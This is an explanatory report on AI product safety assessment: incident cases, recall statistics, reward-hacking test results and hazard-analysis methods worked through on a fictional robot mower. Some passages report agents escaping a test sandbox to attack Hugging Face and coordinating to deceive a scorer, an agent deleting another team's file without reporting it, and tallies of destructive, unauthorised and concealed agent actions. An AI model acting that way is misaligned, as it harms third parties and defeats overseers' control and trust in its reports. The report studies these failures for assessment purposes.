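### A child struck near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation. According to its notice, the collision happened within two blocks of the school during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

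This is the only one of the five road cases with a reported injury, and the one where it is least clear whether the AI malfunctioned. Even an attentive driver may be unable to avoid a child who runs out from behind a parked vehicle, but a careful driver slows down near a school at drop-off time because a child might do that. An investigator therefore has to examine both the car's speed before the child appeared and how quickly it braked. If the car kept to its specification but the specification allowed too high a speed on that street, the problem would be a functional insufficiency under the classification procedure.

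The case became known quickly because Waymo reported it to the regulator the same day and filed a mandatory crash report five days later. The school-bus violations, which caused no collision, became public through videos and school records.

### Agents that escaped from a test

In the sixth case, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke out of the isolated computer environment meant to contain them and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the program that scored the test.

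Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were involved. No customer was using these agents as a product, but the case matters to product assessors because the attack harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

Like the boat-racing agent, these agents pursued a score instead of the task. The boat could only drive in circles inside a game, but an agent with network access can damage other people's systems while it looks for a shortcut.

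### Mechanisms that recur

Waymo's three recalls were all for systematic failures, not broken parts, and the company estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. In the school-bus case, Waymo stated that the sensors for detecting pedestrians and avoiding collisions were fully working while the cars drove past the buses.

In two of the cases, the AI detected the danger but responded wrongly. The cars slowed for school buses but then moved off again, and they slowed for floodwater but might not stop. A test that measures only how well a camera system recognises buses or water would give good results in both cases. Testers also need to check what the product does in the seconds after it recognises something.

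Conflicting aims are another recurring cause. A driverless car should wait for a school bus and should also avoid blocking traffic, but after the update the second aim sometimes overrode the first. In the cybersecurity test, the agents' aim of getting a high score conflicted with staying within the limits of the test. Each aim looks harmless on its own, so a review that checks requirements one at a time can miss the conflict.

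Safeguards failed as well. The remote assistant gave the wrong answer, and the isolated environment did not contain the agents. An assessor who assumes that such a safeguard always works will underestimate the risk.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Individual cases show how products fail, but not how often. Better figures on frequency exist for medical devices because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes both a list of AI-enabled devices and a database of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the list against the database in November 2024. Nearly all the devices had entered the market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, which does not require the maker to test the device on people first.

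Of 950 devices, 60 (6.3%) had at least one recall. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate recall event, which gave 182 events, about three for each recalled device. The 6.3% understates the long-term risk because many of the devices had been on the market for only a short time. After allowing for this, they estimated that 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year of clearance, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five.

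The researchers also grouped the recalls by the cause that the manufacturer gave:

| Manufacturer's stated cause | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Function delayed or lost | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Diagnostic and measurement errors, which one would expect from a faulty model, make up 60% of the recall events. But the categories describe only what went wrong, not which component caused it. If a maker recalls a hospital scanner with an AI program because of a badly calibrated sensor, the recall counts as a measurement error in an AI-enabled device. The study therefore measures how often makers recall devices that contain AI, not how often the AI fails.

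About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Lee and colleagues suggest that the clearance process may overlook early failures of AI. That is plausible, but short follow-up probably exaggerates the difference. By November 2024, a device cleared in late 2023 could only have had an early recall. The researchers acknowledge the limited follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

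Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). One possible explanation is that makers miss some faults when they don't test a device on patients' data. But the researchers could only use published summaries, so makers may have tested some of these devices without reporting it. Companies that skip validation may also be less careful in other ways that lead to recalls.

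The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices but 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch products faster. Sales volume could also explain much of the difference, because doctors have far more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device. The researchers adjusted for validation, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for the number of units in use.

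A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the figures. This statement does not contradict them, and the study describes its method clearly enough for others to repeat the count.

### Consumer products

There is much less evidence about household goods. The Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, in its review for the British product safety regulator, found "limited evidence of concrete harms" from AI in consumer products and concluded that many of the risks remained theoretical. The British government published the review in July 2025, but the researchers did the work between May and September 2024, relying on existing documents without interviewing anyone.

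The Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services' earlier *Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety* (2021) reached the same conclusion using a broader method, which included interviews with 48 people from industry, government, universities and consumer groups. It gives three likely reasons for the lack of evidence: many consumer industries had only begun to use AI, manufacturers were already considering its safety, and it was difficult to work out what part the AI had played when something went wrong.

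The first two reasons suggest there was little harm to find, but the third suggests that some harm may have gone unrecognised. If a robot vacuum cleaner falls down the stairs and hits someone, the owner can't tell whether the sensor was dirty or the model misread a clean signal. According to the 2021 study, consumers often don't even know that a product contains AI.

Later data do little to change the finding of limited evidence of harm. Waymo's recalls fall outside it because the British reviews exclude vehicles, and the American figures on medical devices do not cover ordinary household goods. For smart appliances and household robots, the sources still show limited evidence of harm, but this describes the market of 2024, and many newer products can do more.

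The evidence has grown most for software agents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a website by Reward Hacking in the Wild that collects complaints from public posts, lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. The largest category is overeagerness, with 1,566 reports. Another 622 involve destructive actions, and 237 involve unauthorised access. The site rates the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of the reports and as severe (irreversible or critical) in 121.

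These reports are unverified, according to the site. A language model sorted them into categories, so some labels will be wrong. The published reports come from places such as GitHub and Hacker News, where programmers discuss their work, and people rarely post about an agent that did what they asked. The collection is useful for finding types of failure, but although 17% of the reports involve destructive actions, the share among all agents' mistakes may differ.

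A stricter and much smaller collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had recorded 44 cases. It includes only documented incidents in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of the 44, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to hide what it had done. Concealed failures are especially hard to count because a user who sees a report of success has little reason to look further.

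The gap between 44 and 3,607 comes largely from the collections' different rules for inclusion. Neither number measures how common the problem is, though either could be quoted as if it did.

### How often agents cheat in tests

Unlike a collection of complaints, a test can record the number of attempts. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of the tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and calculated the share of runs in which each model cheated. It keeps the scenarios private so developers cannot train their models on them.

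According to Faisal, the test's scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

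Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four models with openly available weights from 16.6% to 44.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Small differences in the ranking mean little because the results are uncertain; the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Results can also change quickly from one version to the next. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. A company that assessed its product with one model should therefore not assume that the result still holds after its supplier switches to another.

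We can also infer little about a model's other weaknesses from a low rate of cheating. When Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in a document or web page could take control of an agent, Google's newest models were among the most resistant. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. It publishes its conflict-of-interest policy and its data, so outsiders can at least check the calculations.

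These rates are not the share of everyday tasks in which an agent will cheat, because that share also depends on how often the work offers a tempting shortcut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a month and that one in 50 resembles Gray Swan's scenarios. The agent would cheat about 8 times a month at a rate of 4.1%, and about 126 times at 62.8%. If only one task in 1,000 offers such a shortcut, it would cheat less than once a month at the lower rate and about six times at the higher. The company would have to estimate the proportion of tasks that offer a shortcut from its own work.

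### What incident data cannot show

To turn a number of incidents into a rate, an assessor needs to know how much people used the product. The website with 3,607 complaints has no figure for how often people used an agent without complaint. Users reported a problem about once in 2,800 tasks if the complaints came from 10 million tasks, but only about once in 277,000 if they came from a billion. Only the companies that run the agents have figures close to the real number of tasks. Even Lee and colleagues, who knew exactly how many types of device were on the market, did not have the number of patients or scans.

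Under-reporting, by contrast, makes products look safer than they are. The school bus in the January incident had exterior cameras to film vehicles that ignore its stop arm, but a driverless car that passes a bus without cameras on an empty street may leave no record outside the company. Failures that cause no visible damage are even easier to miss. For example, someone may act on a wrong but plausible answer from a chatbot and never learn that it was wrong.

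Under-reporting also makes comparisons between products unreliable. A company that monitors its product closely will find more failures than one that doesn't, so its product may look worse. Laws that require one industry to report failures but not another can also distort comparisons. Waymo must report certain crashes to the regulator, which is why the public knows about a collision with minor injuries in Santa Monica. An assessor who finds no reports about a rival product should ask how its maker would have learned of a failure before taking their absence as a good sign.

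Even a complete list of accidents may not show whether AI was responsible. A nurse who reports that a monitor gave a late alarm may not be able to tell whether the sensor, the network or the learned model caused the delay. If the manufacturer later corrects the fault in a routine software update, the event may never appear as a recall. Lee and colleagues' count leaves out updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so it can miss AI failures. It can also include recalls that had nothing to do with AI, and nobody knows whether the total is too high or too low.

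## Listing the ways the AI could leave its intended behaviour

Incident records are incomplete, and a new product has none, so an assessor also has to work out in advance how the AI could go wrong. The assessor starts with a written description of what the AI should do, then checks whether a departure from it could hurt anyone, and looks for possible departures with methods that engineers first used on chemical plants, aircraft and weapons.

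One example is a fictional robot lawnmower sold for use in daylight. A learned model analyses its camera images, and the mower stops when the model detects a person in its path. Two simpler devices work without the model. A bump stop halts the mower when it touches something, and a guard keeps hands and feet away from the blade.

### Writing down the intended behaviour

Adelard's consultancy report for the British nuclear regulator, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), observes that developers of current AI applications generally do not specify the expected behaviour, which makes hazard analysis very difficult. A team that has not agreed on what the AI should do cannot recognise when it does something else. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) puts poorly specified operating limits first in its list of root causes of AI risk,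 and places the problem at the level of the whole application. The AI developers therefore need help from people who know where and how customers will use the product.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how to turn a vague requirement into a usable one. Their example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads.

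| Vague | Usable |
|---|---|
| The car uses several kinds of sensor to make sure it is within its operating limits. | At least five times a second, the car calculates a score for how confident it is that it is within its operating limits. If the score falls below 0.80, the car starts alerting the driver and slowing down within 100 milliseconds. |

A tester can check the second statement against a recording of the drive, but it is still not sufficient, because the score might be high when the car is in the wrong place. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore add that the car must be right about its operating limits at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. These two figures conflict if each score counts as a classification. Five scores a second makes 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. The maker has to state whether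 it is counting images, decisions, people or journeys, because otherwise a tester may not be able to tell whether the product has breached the requirement.

The description should also cover what the product must not do while doing its job. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that must get into the correct lane before a turn, but must not cross a lane boundary if this would force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. Without the second requirement, the car could meet the first every time by cutting in front of people.

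The mower's intended purpose is to cut grass, and its safety requirement is that it never drives a turning blade towards a person. The definition of "person" needs to include a crouching toddler and someone lying on a blanket. "Daylight" needs to be defined by something the mower can check for itself, such as a minimum light-sensor reading, rather than by clock time, because the sun sets hours earlier in October than in June. The stated performance should give the share of people the camera detects, in which conditions and at what distance, because a detection is useful only if the mower still has room to stop.

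### Would a malfunction endanger anyone?

The EU AI Act's definition of a "safety component" is a convenient way to decide which AI functions need a long analysis, even for products that the Act hardly affects. A component qualifies if it has a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the wording in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A maker therefore cannot avoid the classification just by describing a dangerous function as a convenience feature.

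The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates the difference with household gas appliances. An AI that makes combustion more efficient is meant to save energy and has no safety function. It is still a safety component if, because of the appliance's design, a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. An AI that schedules the heating around the household's habits is not a safety component if the worst result of a malfunction is discomfort or a higher bill. Similarly, an AI that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles could hurt people if it malfunctions, even though its maker may present it as a way to run the lift efficiently.

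The draft puts most smart thermostats in the harmless group, except those whose failure could endanger someone. That depends on the design and on foreseeable use, especially by children and vulnerable people, so the assessor has to consider these users as well as typical ones. If a thermostat turns off the heating on a freezing night, an office worker finds a cold room in the morning, but a frail person who lives alone and can't work the controls may end up in hospital.

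According to the Commission, the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility. That is hard to judge before anyone has estimated probabilities, so it is safer to keep doubtful functions on the list and remove them later. The test also leaves out purely financial harm, so a shop's chatbot that costs customers money by misstating the refund rules is not a safety component.

The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft for consultation on 19 May 2026 and aims to adopt them by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The draft quotes the definition from before the July amendment, but its examples still apply because the amendment kept both ways of meeting the definition. Even the final version will not be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification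 high-risk AI systems* treats the draft as a strong indication of the Commission's approach, which national authorities are expected to follow.

The mower's person detector qualifies on both grounds. A route-planning model, which looks like a convenience, also qualifies if an error could send the mower through a gap in the hedge and onto a pavement. An AI system that qualifies is not automatically high-risk under the Act, since that also depends on whether product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that only a few of the Act's provisions now apply directly to machinery, a category that would normally include a mower.

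### Components rated as not safety-relevant

Carmakers have their own screening step. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the people involved can prevent the harm). Together, the ratings give a safety level from A to D. The least risky combinations get "QM", for quality management, which means that the standard sets no special safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that many engineers wrongly take this to mean that a QM component is harmless.

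In the paper's counterexample, a car is travelling on a road that looks like a motorway and runs close to a real one. The AI wrongly locates the car on the motorway and offers the hands-off function, which is designed only for motorways. The driver accepts. The car then follows an incorrectly calculated path, leaves its lane and hits something.

Abbaspour and colleagues rate the possible injuries as severe, the situation as improbable and the event as normally controllable, which gives QM. They also note in their worksheet that the event is not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is safe. Under ISO 21448, however, engineers have to examine the remaining risk because the ratings for severity and controllability are both above zero.

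This is a worked example, not evidence from accidents, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high rather than measuring it. The QM rating depends on a fragile judgement about whether the driver can react in time. If a driver whose hands are off the wheel cannot, the event becomes "difficult to control" and the same table gives level A. The function makes this more likely because it encourages drivers to let go of the wheel, and they may not know which roads it is designed for. An assessor who relies on human supervision should therefore ask how the product changes the supervisor's behaviour.

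### Foreseeable misbehaviour

Makers already have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse by customers. Wiggins and Hume propose a counterpart for the AI, "foreseeable misbehaviour", which covers cases where the AI does not quite work as expected, but in a way that people could reasonably foresee for the task. They propose this in *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, slides for the 61508 Association, an industry group concerned with the functional safety standard IEC 61508.

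Wiggins and Hume use the example of an AI that cleans a carpet. It might spend too long on one section or repeatedly miss a section, even if nothing is broken. For each such case, they consider how severe the consequences are, how often the AI runs and meets the triggering conditions, how often the behaviour then creates a hazard, and whether someone can detect and limit it. A missed patch of carpet is a nuisance, but it would be much more serious if a disinfecting robot missed the same patch of an operating theatre every night.

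The Commission's draft lists most of the ways an AI can depart from its intended behaviour: wrong outputs, loss of function, instability, drift and delays. The list should also include confident errors and users' reactions.

| Departure | What it could mean for the mower |
|---|---|
| Wrong output | The model mistakes a crouching child for a shrub. |
| No output | The detection software crashes, and the mower drives on as if the lawn were empty. |
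| Late output | The model recognises the child when the mower is too close to stop. |
| Unstable output | The detection flickers from one image to the next, so the mower repeatedly stops and starts. |
| Drift | The lens gets scratched over two summers, and the model misses more people. |
| Confident error | The model is almost certain that the lawn is empty, so a check for low confidence does not react. |
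| User's reaction | The parents have seen the mower stop for them many times, so they leave a toddler alone on the lawn. |

The second row is easy to overlook. If the model sends a message only when it detects someone, the mower's controller can't tell an empty lawn from a software crash. The designers can solve this by making the model send a regular signal even when it detects nobody.

Over-trust is also hard to find by examining the AI alone, because it grows when the AI works well. Parents learn to stay nearby if a detector fails every day, but not if it fails once a year. Too many false alarms reduce trust, and an owner who is tired of them may switch the detection off.

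### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a list of the product's components. For each one, the team asks how it could fail, what would cause the failure, how the failure would affect the product and which safeguards exist. Many teams also score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10 each, and multiply the three scores to decide which failures to work on first.

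Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, applied this and other traditional methods to a self-driving factory vehicle that carries materials between machines. Chambers works in the science division of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, but the presentation does not represent its policy. In the FMEA, the vision system's failure to interpret its surroundings scores 9 for severity, 5 for frequency and 7 for detection. Multiplied together, these give 315, the highest result in the analysis.

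The multiplication can also mislead. An attack on the sensor input that makes the vehicle miss a real obstacle has the maximum severity of 10, but its total is 160, lower than the 168 for a planning failure that causes poor routes and erratic movements. A team that worked down the list would deal with the planning failure before the attack. Teams should review the most severe failures separately, whatever their totals. The frequency scores are also weak for AI, because they often rest on judgement rather than measured failures.

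FMEA works well for the mower's bump stop, which can stick open, stick closed or react slowly. The person detector is harder to analyse because its one obvious failure mode, "misses a person", covers thousands of situations. The team has to split it by condition, such as low sun, a wet lens, a child behind a chair or a person in green clothes, and nobody can tell when that list is complete. The team can also analyse the process that produced the model. For example, Chambers includes contaminated training data as a failure mode, with corrupted sources and manual entry errors among its causes.

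Because FMEA examines components one at a time, it can miss dangers that arise from how they interact. Waymo's school-bus recall involved new predictions that combined with an old rule for clearing the way and moved cars past stopped buses. A worksheet that listed the predictions and the rule in separate rows might not have revealed the problem.

### Guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) uses a list of words to help a team imagine how a system could deviate from its intended behaviour. Chemical engineers developed it for process plants, where a team might combine "flow" with "no", "more" and "reverse" and discuss what each would mean for a particular pipe. A team can apply "late" and "no" equally well to an AI's output.

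Chambers adds guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". For the factory vehicle, "misinterpretation" of sensor input could mean that the AI takes a reflective floor for open space and hits someone. "Bias amplification" in the training data could mean that it detects dark objects poorly. "Overconfidence" could mean that the vehicle overestimates its clearance and attempts a risky manoeuvre. A team studying the mower might use "misinterpretation" to identify glare on wet grass as a possible source of error.

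HAZOP finds departures from the intended behaviour that happen while every part is working, which an FMEA tends to leave out. But its guide words are only prompts, so if nobody on the team knows that glare can confuse a camera, glare will not appear on the worksheet. The team should therefore include people who have seen the model fail in tests. HAZOP also looks for deviations from the design intent, so it finds little if the mower's intended behaviour is specified only as "detects people reliably".

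After finding a deviation, the team still needs to find its cause. Schnitzer and colleagues' list can help, because it sorts root causes by the stage of the AI's life cycle at which they arise. They discuss object detectors that recognise dark-skinned pedestrians less reliably than light-skinned ones. The cause may be biased training data, the score that training optimises, or the measure that developers use to judge the model. More data would not necessarily correct the last two.

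### Fault trees

In a fault tree, the team works in the opposite direction, from the accident back to its causes. It joins causes with "or" where one is enough and with "and" where several must occur together. For example, the mower's blade injures a child only if the detector misses the child and the remaining safeguards also fail to prevent contact.

The tree helps show which combinations of causes lead to an accident and whether a single cause can defeat several safeguards. In Chambers's tree for a collision of the factory vehicle, "insufficient or biased training data" appears in two places. Engineers who treat those two branches as independent will underestimate the probability that both fail together.

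A related worksheet shows how easily this happens. Chambers starts with a navigation error that occurs once in ten years and multiplies its frequency by the failure probabilities of four safeguards, which gives one collision in a million years. The first safeguard is an anomaly detector with a failure probability of one in ten. Chambers warns that the detector and the main AI could fail together if both learned from similar data, but still multiplies as if their failures were independent. If the detector always failed along with the AI, the result would be one collision in 100,000 years, which is ten times as frequent and exactly at the target.

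Fault trees are less useful for explaining what happens inside a learned model. Some of Chambers's branches end in causes such as "algorithmic blind spots", which means only that the model will fail in situations nobody has identified yet. Unlike a worn switch, this gives an engineer nothing specific to fix. The tree also starts from accidents the team has already thought of, so it will not reveal a new type of accident.

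### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as control problems. The team draws a diagram of everything that gives instructions or feedback, including software, sensors, motors and people. It then checks four ways each instruction could be unsafe: the controller does not give it when it is needed, gives it when it is harmful, gives it at the wrong time, or ends it too soon or too late.

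For the mower's instruction to stop, the first possibility is that the detector misses a child and the mower doesn't stop. The second is a sudden stop when someone is walking close behind, and the third is a stop that comes too late. The fourth is less obvious. The mower stops for a child, the child steps out of the camera's view but stays beside the mower, and the mower starts again. The detector has made no mistake, because nobody is in the picture.

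The team next turns the unsafe instructions into rules and works out how the product could break them. One rule might be that the mower must wait for some time after a person disappears from view. Abbaspour and colleagues derived their rule about the 0.80 confidence score from this kind of safety analysis, for which they name STPA and fault trees as options. The hazard in their case was a car that does not notice it is about to leave its operating limits.

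An STPA diagram includes people, so the analysis can find problems such as people trusting the AI too much or control being handed over badly. Wiggins and Hume recommend asking what happens if a handover to a person or another system is too slow, too fast or too frequent. In one case, a remote assistant for a Waymo car gave the wrong answer about a school bus. An STPA diagram would have included that answer as an instruction that could be wrong, while an FMEA of the car's components would have had no row for the assistant.

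STPA does not provide probabilities or identify which images the detector will get wrong. It can show that the mower must not miss a crouching child, but only tests can determine whether the mower will miss one. The result also depends on the diagram. If the team leaves the neighbour's children out of it because they are not customers, the analysis will omit them too.

### Khlaaf's criticism of hardware methods

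Khlaaf's objection that methods for random breakdowns do not uncover design problems applies especially to FMEA and fault trees. Methods that concentrate on parts also miss failures that arise only from the system as a whole. These problems are worse with learned models than with ordinary software, because developers set up the training but do not decide what the model learns from it.

A product can be dangerous even when it does what its makers intended. Khlaaf therefore recommends methods that start with hazards to people, such as the US military's system safety standard MIL-STD-882E. Khlaaf also considers STPA or similar techniques necessary for analysing interactions between subsystems.

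Chambers in effect replies that engineers can adapt the old methods. None of the new guide words depends on breakdowns being random, and a team can use an FMEA worksheet to record causes and effects without claiming to know a failure rate. The old methods are also practical because many safety engineers already know them and can use them with AI specialists.

The evidence for this reply is limited. Chambers calls the worksheets conceptual and the approach an initial step, suitable for simple AI-based systems. The case study shows that people can fill in the worksheets with plausible AI hazards, but it does not compare those hazards with the failures of a real vehicle, so nobody knows how many hazards the worksheets missed. It also leaves out hardware faults and faults that cross between hardware and AI.

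Khlaaf is right about the inside of the model, because an assessor learns little about why or when a neural network fails from an FMEA row that rates its failure frequency 5 out of 10. But an AI-based product also contains motors, switches, batteries and brakes, which do fail in the ways FMEA assumes, and the assessor needs to know what happens when one of them fails at the same time as the AI. Khlaaf allows for this, describing FMEA as a method for component defects that belongs within a broader framework. Adelard similarly recommends considering the entire system before analysing the AI component. For the mower, that means starting with the ways it could injure someone, then using STPA to find unsafe instructions, and then using guide words and FMEA for the details.

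### The mower's hazards

The first list for the mower contains three entries that involve the AI and two that don't.

| Entry | How someone could get hurt | Part played by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed child | The mower drives into a child because the detection is wrong, late or missing. | Direct cause |
| Sudden stop | The model takes a shadow for a person, and someone close behind trips over the mower. | Direct cause |
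| Dusk use | The mower runs in poor light, where its maker has not shown that the camera can detect people. | Used outside its operating limits |
| Blade contact while cleaning | The owner turns the mower over to remove grass, and the blade moves. | None |
| Battery fire | A damaged or faulty battery overheats. | None |

The bump stop does not completely prevent the first accident, because it reacts only after the mower has touched the child. It can limit the injury, and the guard then has to keep the child's hands and feet away from the blade. The assessor should check whether the bump stop and the guard also work for a child who is lying down, since the camera may be worst at detecting a child in that position.

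The mower may run at dusk for two reasons. The owner may choose to mow in the evening, despite the instructions, because the family uses the garden during the day. This is reasonably foreseeable misuse. Or the owner may set a schedule in June and forget about it, so that by September the mower is working in the dark. A warning in the manual is little help in the second case, because the owner never decided to mow in the dark. This is a reason to have the mower check the light itself.

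The ordinary entries belong on the same list because the AI can make them more likely. A false alarm that stops the mower is harmless in itself. But if false alarms keep stopping it, the owner may suspect that grass is blocking the mower and turn it over to look, perhaps without switching it off first, putting their hands close to the blade.

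## Estimating how often the AI will fail

Each AI entry on the hazard list needs a probability. The easiest figure to find is usually the error rate on the developer's test set, such as a detector missing 1% of people. This rate is not a probability of harm, because it describes errors on a set of images rather than over a year of use, and it counts harmless errors the same as ones that could kill.

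### From an error rate to a probability of harm

Three factors connect the AI's errors to injuries:

injuries per year = dangerous encounters per year × chance that the AI is wrong in one × chance that nothing else prevents the injury

Suppose a motorised gate has a camera meant to keep it from closing on people. Someone stands in its path 200 times a year, the camera misses one person in 100, and one miss in 50 leads to an injury because neither the person nor the gate's pressure-sensitive edge prevents it. That gives 200 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.04 injuries a year, or one in 25 years. Most owners will never see an injury, but a maker with 10,000 such gates in use should expect about 400 a year.

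The second factor is the error rate in dangerous encounters, which may differ from the rate on the test set. If people mostly stand in the gate's path after dark, while they unload the car, and the camera performs worst then, the test-set average is too low. An average over all conditions would also be wrong for the third factor, because darkness makes it harder for the person to notice that the gate is moving.

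Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) applied this reasoning to automated cars in *MTBF Model for AVs* (MTBF stands for mean time between failures). They multiplied the rate of perception errors by the chance that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. For instance, failing to detect the car in front has no consequences if that car is pulling away. By their figures, a human driver has a severe accident about once in 100,000 hours, so they aimed for one collision in a million hours. Using recordings of German motorway traffic, they calculated that the car would have to make fewer than one relevant perception error per 100,000 hours to meet that target.

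The model by Oboril and colleagues treats perception errors and dangerous situations as independent. This is doubtful because some conditions contribute to both. Heavy rain, for example, hides vehicles from a camera and also lengthens braking distances. As a partial remedy, they propose calculating each speed range and type of driving separately, then adding the results, weighted by how often each occurs. This helps because independence is a more reasonable assumption within a narrow category, such as motorway driving in rain at 100 to 130 km/h. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, similarly proposes recording a separate failure probability for each range of inputs.

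### Images, encounters and years

Counting encounters instead of images can greatly change an error rate. Pai works through an example from aviation, an emergency braking system that also warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The calculation covers only the warning.

The target is fewer than 2 missed warnings in 10,000 taxi operations. This is lenient by aviation standards because the pilots are the main safeguard, and the warning only matters if they are distracted. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the detector examines 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If every image has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, then

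P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to k = 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result stays within the target as long as p is below about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At exactly 0.1, the formula gives about 5 failures in 100,000 approaches, a quarter of what the target allows.

On paper, a detector that misses the sign in one image in ten therefore gives a system that fails once in 20,000 approaches. With the same detector, an aircraft that passes such a sign 1,000 times a year (an invented figure) would miss a warning about once in 20 years, and a fleet of 500 would miss about 25 a year.

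### What breaks when errors cluster

Pai's calculation treats the detector's errors like random hardware failures, assuming that an error on one image is independent of errors on the others. Pai acknowledges that real image sequences are different, because the 12 images come from one video.

The images in the example must be similar because they are taken so close together. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second squared, so it travels about 66 metres before it stops. The detector must find the sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres for detection. The aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, so a sign that is faded or in glare in the first image will still be faded or in glare in the twelfth.

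Suppose one sign in 100 is so faded that the detector misses it in every image. The system then fails in at least 1% of approaches, 50 times the target, although the average miss rate per image can still be 10%. In the extreme case, the detector misses the sign in every image of one approach out of ten and in no images of the others. The average miss rate per image is again 10%, but the system fails in 10% of approaches.

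Research on cars supports this concern. According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. For example, a distant black car absorbs much of the light from a laser scanner. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Collisions depended much more on the length of the gaps in detection than on the overall share of successful detections. The car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

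*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. If the car's detector misses the vehicle in 9 consecutive images, the tracking software loses it, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses the vehicle in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in 14 particular images in a row is 1 in 100 trillion. If the average is still 10% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is about 2.5%. *The missing link* (2021) therefore calls for an explicit formula that connects errors in single images to the sequences of errors that cause accidents.

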